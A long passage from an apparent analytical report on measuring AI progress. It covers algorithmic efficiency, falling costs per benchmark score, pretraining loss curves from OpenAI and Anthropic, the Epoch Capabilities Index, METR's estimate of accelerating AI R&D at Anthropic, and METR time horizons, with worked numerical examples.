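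But the paper suggests another reason why the gains grew with scale. Researchers knew that budgets were rising, so they may have looked for methods that worked well in large training runs. If compute had stayed the same, they might have found more improvements for small runs. The algorithms that researchers chose to develop don't show how many others they could have found.

The question matters for forecasts in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without much additional hardware. If past gains needed growing compute, they make such an acceleration look easier than it would be. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the correction is small when companies compare their algorithms every year or so. One of Davidson's invented examples works like this:

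- In 2025 a company trains its best model with 1 × 10^25 operations.
- In 2026 it uses new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 operations. The old algorithms would have needed 10 × 10^25 to match the result, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold.
- If the company had used the new algorithms with the 2025 budget, the old ones would have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 to match them. The gain without additional compute is therefore 2.5-fold.

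The error is modest because compute only tripled between the measurements. A comparison between 2012 and 2023, when compute grew by many orders of magnitude, can have a much larger error. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data needed to check. Until they do, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little without a training budget and a reference model.

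### The price of a fixed level of performance

Users care more about what an answer costs than about how much compute went into training. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch study of the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, chess and other games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, leaving about 8% of the original price after a year (0.53⁴), a roughly 13-fold fall. The match with the growth in effective compute is a coincidence.

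In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in price. The score corrects for guessing, so 75% means the models answered 81.25% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains.

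The price in that example fell much faster than average. The price of a given level of performance typically fell by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) just after models first reached it, and by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, though they did not test this. Prices also fell faster for mathematics than for games.

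Earlier studies found an even wider range. Epoch AI had calculated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Epoch's older figures used the price per token, while the new study also counts how many tokens a model uses. This is a better measure now that reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer.

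For comparison, the price of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025, and the price of computing fell 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001. Epoch states that AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, based on the logarithms of the annual rates. This means AI prices fall as much in one year as sequencing prices did in about four.

The 13-fold fall in price may overstate how much more efficient algorithms became. If computing were still getting cheaper at its pre-2001 rate, hardware would explain a factor of 1.5, leaving a factor of 8.6 for everything else. That remainder includes smaller models, better software for running them and lower profit margins. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's post points out that AI companies lose money and may be subsidising their users. Developers may also have trained cheap models specifically for these benchmarks. If so,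 the price of useful work fell more slowly than the price of achieving a given benchmark score.

The cost of training frontier language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch estimate cited in the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Developers have used much of the gain in efficiency to build more capable models instead of spending less.

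## Prediction loss and abilities that appear suddenly

Developers can measure pretraining loss, a language model's average prediction error, on the same text for a weak model from 2019 and a leading one from 2026. The loss is still falling long after most benchmarks of that period have saturated. But people want models to write programs or prove theorems, and those abilities have sometimes appeared much more abruptly than the loss fell.

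### Loss and perplexity

Before each token of a text, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss depends only on the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came:

Loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Suppose a text begins "She poured the" and continues "tea into his cup":

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln *p* |
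|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| into | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| his | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| cup | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The average, 1.15, is the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.2, so the model's predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely words. OpenAI publishes the loss under the name log-perplexity. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of 0, but real text is never fully predictable. Around 1950, Claude Shannon tried to measure how unpredictable English is.

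### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in training compute:

Loss = (constant ÷ compute)^0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute. Researchers at Baidu had found similar curves in 2017, but Kaplan's group followed some of the trends across more than seven orders of magnitude.

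Under a power law of this form, the loss would eventually fall to zero, which is impossible because real text is not fully predictable. In 2022 the DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla added a floor to the formula, estimated at 1.69 for the text they used, and applied power laws only to the part of the loss above it.

These laws let developers forecast a model's loss before paying for a large training run. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. GPT-4's abilities were harder to predict.

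### Do abilities really emerge?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until accuracy jumped at about 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, but models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

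Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that harsh scoring had created most of these jumps. Suppose a task has ten steps and an answer counts only if all ten are right:

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
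| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

Accuracy per step rises by 15 points each time. On a 50-question test, the first improvement would probably go unnoticed, while the last would look like a breakthrough.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, and the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, they found that small models got some sums right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

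This explains the shape of many curves, but the jumps still matter. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. For someone who needs all ten steps to be right, the success rate really does rise from one in ten to six in ten. Partial credit helps researchers forecast a jump only if they choose the right partial score beforehand and know how it translates into success. OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4 on one set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute.

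Some jumps also appear on scores that change continuously. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes and compared them by loss instead of size. On MMLU and school mathematics problems, the models performed at chance level until their loss fell below about 2.2, and then improved, and this pattern remained when the team used continuous scores. Models of different sizes did about equally well if they had the same loss, which suggests that loss is the finer measure needed to recognise a threshold. But the team tested models straight after pretraining, before the later training that now accounts for much of what models can do.

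### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of 13 of the company's models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The company keeps this code private, so a model should not be able to score well by remembering it from training. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations, quotes someone at OpenAI as saying "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

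In METR's analysis of the series, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

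The break may be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its sample is small. Code is also a narrow kind of text, and Pachocki concedes that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

Another possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cut a passage into 1,000 tokens, on which GPT-4 had an average loss of 0.91, or 910 in total. If the new one cut the same passage into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model would have an average loss of 0.96. Without a correction, the curve would understate GPT-4o's improvement, and part of the flat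 stretch before 2026 would be due to the new tokenizer. The steep fall afterwards would remain if the later models share a tokenizer.

Microsoft has tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample with the same tokenizer and reports a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This is some reassurance that the sample suits models other than OpenAI's. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests that companies with different tokenizers measure loss per byte of text instead of per token.

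Even if the numbers are right, the break may be less dramatic than it looks. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of research. The company could then scale up quickly because it had acquired many more chips in the meantime. In 2025, Transformer reported that researchers at Epoch AI thought the pause in scaling was temporary and that GPT-6 would need more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

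The early figures support this explanation. GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 within about a year of GPT-3.5, which is at least half the 2026 rate, but Mowshowitz points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. METR's line for 2022 to early 2026 therefore averages a fast fall and a long period of little change. A single line from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to a loss of 0.76 in autumn 2026 falls by about 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is two to three times that.

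Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation. But he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. If OpenAI was only catching up, the fast decline should end soon, whereas growing help from AI could prolong it. Less than a year of data is too little to distinguish between these possibilities.

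Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because Anthropic uses different text and units. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A large part of the sevenfold figure therefore looks like a recovery specific to OpenAI.

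### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki compares the loss of several models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

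GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores are 22 points apart. Epoch AI finds that the leading score on its public version of the index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. At the old rate, the difference in loss between the two models equals about a month of progress. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

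The AECI scores come from a competitor of OpenAI, but Epoch's public index gives similar scores of 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3. Kaplan's explanation is reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward. It greatly improves what a model can do but leaves the pretraining loss almost unchanged. Pachocki had already listed this as one of the weaknesses of his measure.

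Reinforcement learning may also explain why the loss curve bends in 2026 while Epoch's index and METR's own do not. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way while their loss was flat. In 2026 they may have improved more through better prediction, which would explain why their benchmark scores rose steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and Techkoll points out that METR's notes get less review than its reports.

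Loss is hard to use as a measure of progress, even for pretraining alone, because nobody knows the floor, or lowest possible loss, for OpenAI's code. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removes 21% of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.84 to 0.76 removes 33%. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. If he is right, a straight line through the losses understates recent progress, and the curve could later flatten without progress slowing.

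The measure would also become less reliable if companies had a reason to manipulate it. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan objects that a developer could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on loss alone would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

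### The mathematics results of 2026

OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year when, according to Pachocki, a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, which means it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

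A small improvement in reliability could have produced a burst of that size. If every proof needed 50 correct steps, a model that got each step right 87% of the time would complete about 0.1% of the proofs, or 4 out of 4,000. At 95%, it would complete about 8%, or more than 300. Real proofs vary in length and often need a new idea, so this example only illustrates how steep the change can be.

Collections of open problems make the change steeper still. They leave out problems that mathematicians have already solved, so a model can improve for years without solving any that remain. Once it surpasses the people who tried them, it may soon be able to solve many of them. There were signs of improvement before that point. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.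 Publishing hundreds of results on one day also made the progress look more sudden than it was.

Proof-checking software could produce a jump without any change in the model. If a checker catches every wrong step and the model gets one retry at each, accuracy per step rises from 80% to 96%, assuming the retry is as likely to succeed as the first try. The chance of completing ten steps then rises from 11% to 66%. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check, though OpenAI may have added some of it after finding the proofs. Checking also makes very long proofs possible, such as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic has since cut to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

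The evidence so far fits a threshold better than a leap in underlying ability, but progress toward the threshold was not steady. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025. At METR's earlier rate of 0.022 a year, OpenAI would have reached 0.76 around the middle of 2030, but it got there by November 2026 at the latest. Three or four years is a long time in AI, but it is too little to count as a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

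It is also uncertain how much the lower loss contributed. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of events but notes that everything tends to improve at once, so the correlation does not show that better prediction caused the mathematical results. Anthropic and Google produced major results in the same autumn, although Anthropic's loss curve has no equally sharp bend. A better test would give OpenAI's earlier models the same 4,000 problems, with the same reinforcement learning and number of attempts. If partial progress rose gradually as the loss fell, that would support the threshold explanation, but if even partial progress changed suddenly, that would point to a real jump.

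Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the recent rate, or in about three years at the earlier rate.

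## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Pretraining loss leaves out much of what a model learns in later training, and most benchmarks saturate within a few years. Researchers can avoid both problems by putting many benchmarks on one scale, which lets them compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both. The best-known index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The top ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and its growth seems to have sped up again since late 2025. Critics argue that the scale could make steady progress look like acceleration.

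### How one model links two tests

Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question on the same scale. Epoch treats each benchmark as a question that a model can get partly right, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

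Apart from the slope, this is the Elo formula in different units, with the benchmark as the opponent. The slope, also called discrimination, determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose models A and B both take an old test, on which A scores 50% and B scores 88%. Only B takes a newer test, and it scores 27%. If both tests have a slope of 1, the formula can be reversed:

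Ability − difficulty = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

This gives 0 for A and 2 for B on the old test, and −1 for B on the new one. B is therefore 2 units more able than A, and the new test is 3 units harder than the old one. A has never taken the new test, but the formula predicts it would score about 5%.

These units have no natural zero or size, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and B play those roles here, each unit is worth 10 points:

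| Model or test | Units | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 0 | 130 |
| Model A | 0 | 130 |
| Model B | 2 | 150 |
| New test | 3 | 160 |
| Model C | 4 | 170 |

Model C came out later and took only the new test, scoring 73%. It has no test in common with A, but B's two scores connect them and put C 40 points ahead of A. That lead depends on how accurate B's scores are. If B had scored 20% on the new test instead of 27%, the new test and model C would both move up by about 4 points. Epoch's data contain many such links, so one inaccurate score distorts the results less.

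Real benchmarks also have different slopes. Epoch estimates that ARC-AGI (an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3) and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4. But a model needs only about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, the leading models would take 11 months to cover that range on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML, so progress would look much faster to someone who watched only ARC-AGI.

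A single ability score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. There seems to be a strong common factor, but a single score still hides differences between models. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that matches a typical 160-rated model on mathematics but scores 155 overall because it is weaker elsewhere. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability score with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

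### The Bayesian version

Epoch now estimates the index with a Bayesian model, which starts with wide ranges of possible values for ability, difficulty and slope, then narrows them together using only benchmark scores. Epoch publishes the average of each AI model's ability range as its score, along with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value. The calculation assumes nothing about how ability relates to an AI model's release date, developer or training compute, so a steady trend over time cannot simply be a product of the method.

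The Bayesian model also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and assumes that noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for AI models that score around 50%, which corresponds to about 4 index points. For an AI model that scores around 95%, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 percentage points, but this corresponds to about 9 index points because the curve is much flatter there. It would take about five scores near 95% to locate an AI model on the index as precisely as one score near 50%. Epoch therefore includes an AI model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

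Claude Fable 5, which led the index in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, has an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that range covers more than five months of progress. The two reference models have no interval because Epoch fixes their scores and measures all other models relative to them.

Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates the index. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in earlier data, but GPT-5.2 was ahead by 153.3 to 153.1 in later data. Differences of one or two points between models therefore mean little.

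### The acceleration of 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposed using it to detect accelerations. Epoch has since published two comparisons that both find one, with different rates. Aigazine's *AI capability scores jump 89% faster since April 2024* gives the yearly figures for the comparison by date:

| Comparison | Slower rate (points a year) | Faster rate (points a year) | Ratio |
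|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after April 2024 | 8.1 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Other models and reasoning models | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |

The comparison by date puts the best models of each period on the same line, whatever their type, so its later line includes the switch to reasoning models. That switch raised the leading score, which makes the line steeper. The comparison by type puts reasoning models on a separate line from September 2024 and continues the line for other models until GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

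The starting points differ too. The line for other models begins with GPT-4 at 126, while the data for the comparison by date go back to late 2021, when the best score was about 109. The leading score rose by about 17 points in the 15 months before GPT-4 and by less than 2 in the 13 months after it. A line that begins with GPT-4 therefore gives a lot of weight to a slow period. The rise before GPT-4 was almost as fast as the rise since reasoning models appeared, so the acceleration of 2024 may have been partly a return to the earlier pace. But the earliest scores are too uncertain to settle this, as the interval for the 109 is 89 to 116.

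*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) reports that no model since GPT-4 has led the index for anywhere near as long. The leader has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took first place in February 2024, and the median time in first place is about seven weeks. More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, because companies now release gains that they would once have saved for the next big model.

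Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI progress, using data mostly from 2023 onwards. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This method favours curves that forecast well over ones that only fit past data.

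| Measure | Did it accelerate? |
|---|---|
| ECI | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's task length | Yes |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| Index based on WeirdML | No |

For the three measures that accelerated, two straight lines gave the best predictions overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. It also could not separate the effect of reasoning from other changes that came within a few months of it, such as more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer.

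The jump in level was small compared with the change in rate. o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 136.6, while the best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 130 that June. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 1.1 years. It took less than three months, so o1-mini was about 11 months ahead of that pace. This is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, but it fits the pattern Grace noticed in older technologies, where jumps tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress.

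WeirdML may have missed the acceleration because it allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch's researchers warn that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

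### Mythos and the scores of late 2026

The leading ECI score rose in roughly a straight line from September 2024 to the summer of 2026, then climbed above that trend. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch said a week later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. If the leading score had risen at 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's score in June, it would have reached about 168 by November, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend.

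An argument about whether such a break had already happened began in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview and concerned a different index, Anthropic's AECI. Anthropic had built AECI by adapting Epoch's code and used it in the safety evaluations for Mythos Preview, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. According to hugobowne's notes on Epoch AI, AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

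Later estimates pointed to an acceleration in the AECI trend, although Mythos Preview had looked like a single jump because Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend again. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's own estimate rose during the autumn from at least 1.5 times the old rate to about 1.7 times, and that adding more unreleased models raised it to 1.9 times, which matches METR's figure.

Later releases make the claim of a single jump hard to defend, even with public data. On Epoch's index, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 in April, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Scores rose 18 points in less than seven months, while the earlier rate for leading models would have produced a gain of about 8. Some of the gain may reflect a difference between the Opus and Fable lines. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, the gain was 5.7 points instead of the expected 3.8,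 a difference well within the margin of error. The case for an acceleration therefore depends largely on the most recent models.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and internal analyses. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

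METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The choice of method therefore adds about as much uncertainty as the statistical error.

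A rough version of this comparison is possible with Epoch's public scores. It starts in February 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, which was then the best model from any company, and ends with Claude Fable 5.2:

| Best model from | February 2024 to autumn 2025 (points a year) | Autumn 2025 to November 2026 (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 24.3 | 1.9 |
| Any company | 14.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 |

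The ratios are close to METR's, even though ECI and AECI use mostly different benchmarks. But they depend on only a few models, and METR may already have seen Fable 5.2 under a codename, so this is not a fully independent check. The table suggests that the two ratios differ because some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. Its best model was more than 3 points behind the leader in autumn 2025 and shared the lead a year later.

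METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models less to public benchmarks than its competitors do. A similar problem affects revenue, another possible sign of acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, so total growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company had accelerated.

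METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, AI would be adding as much progress each year as used to take about 0.8 years. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI mostly helps human researchers rather than doing whole projects alone.

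The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Such answers are hard to interpret, but they could be consistent with the company progressing twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work on a project 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the project would take about half as long. Staff may also be doing extra work that adds little to the next model.

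Outsiders cannot check most of these conclusions. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could disclose the removal but not the evidence. It says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own team disagreed. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes could show others how to go faster.

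METR was able to compare Anthropic's public statements with the company's private data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

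METR's estimate could be too high or too low. METR notes that AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which could exaggerate the acceleration. But some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### Whether the scale can show an acceleration

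All these results assume that a gain of 10 points means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says this is true in theory, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each step comes from the statistical model, as it does with IQ. An IQ increase from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. If ECI is only ordinal, it cannot show that progress has accelerated.

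The formula itself shows how serious this objection is. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, let *A* be *e* raised to a tenth of the model's index score and *D* be *e* raised to a tenth of the benchmark's difficulty. The formula then becomes:

Expected score = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

This version predicts exactly the same benchmark results, and the change also works for other slopes. But a steady rise on one scale is an accelerating rise on the other:

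| Year | Index score | *A*, relative to year 0 | Yearly gain in *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 140 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 150 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 160 | 20.1 | 12.7 |

Benchmark results cannot show which scale is right. A similar choice of scale arises with METR's task length. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of task length, so steady progress in points was exponential progress in hours.

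Shrinking all gains above a score of 130 could also remove the acceleration of 2024, but the formula would then need a bend at just the level where reasoning models appeared. A smooth formula that fits all the benchmarks is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it, but it doesn't prove that the index's steps are equal.

A related objection is that people write new benchmarks that the best current models can almost pass, and developers then train their models on similar tasks. The post argues that the acceleration of 2024 may have appeared in both ECI and METR's task length because the two measures share this problem. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this explanation, but it also fits a real acceleration limited to mathematics and ordinary programming.

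The objection about the scale does not apply to comparisons that need only the order of the scores and their dates. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored lower than the reasoning model o1 had two months earlier, and stretching the scale cannot reverse that order. Anthropic had the leading model in February 2024. By September 2025, its best model scored about the same as OpenAI's o3 had five months earlier, and by November 2026 Anthropic shared the lead again. Whatever the true size of a point, Anthropic therefore fell behind its competitors between the first two dates and caught up between the last two.

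This reply works only for comparisons between groups of models. It can't show that the whole field has accelerated, because the field has no other group to be compared with. Measuring that acceleration would require a unit that doesn't depend on which benchmarks exist, such as effective compute. METR saw Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, which might allow such a measurement, but its public report relies mainly on AECI.

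## The length of tasks that AI can complete

Human working time is one candidate for a unit of AI progress that stays the same across benchmarks. METR uses it to measure an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task that the agent is expected to complete with a given success rate. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2023. But METR's original tasks are now too easy to measure the best models, and agents do much worse at real work than their time horizons suggest.

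### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a financial program run 30 times faster on a graphics processor. A computer can score every answer.

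METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long.

Next, an agent, which is a model plus software that lets it use tools, makes six separate attempts at each task. METR then fits the same kind of curve that Epoch uses for its index, with the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty:

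Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × *n*))

Here *n* is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the agent's 50% time horizon, and it is negative for tasks longer than that. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 would do as follows:

| Human time | *n* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 65% |
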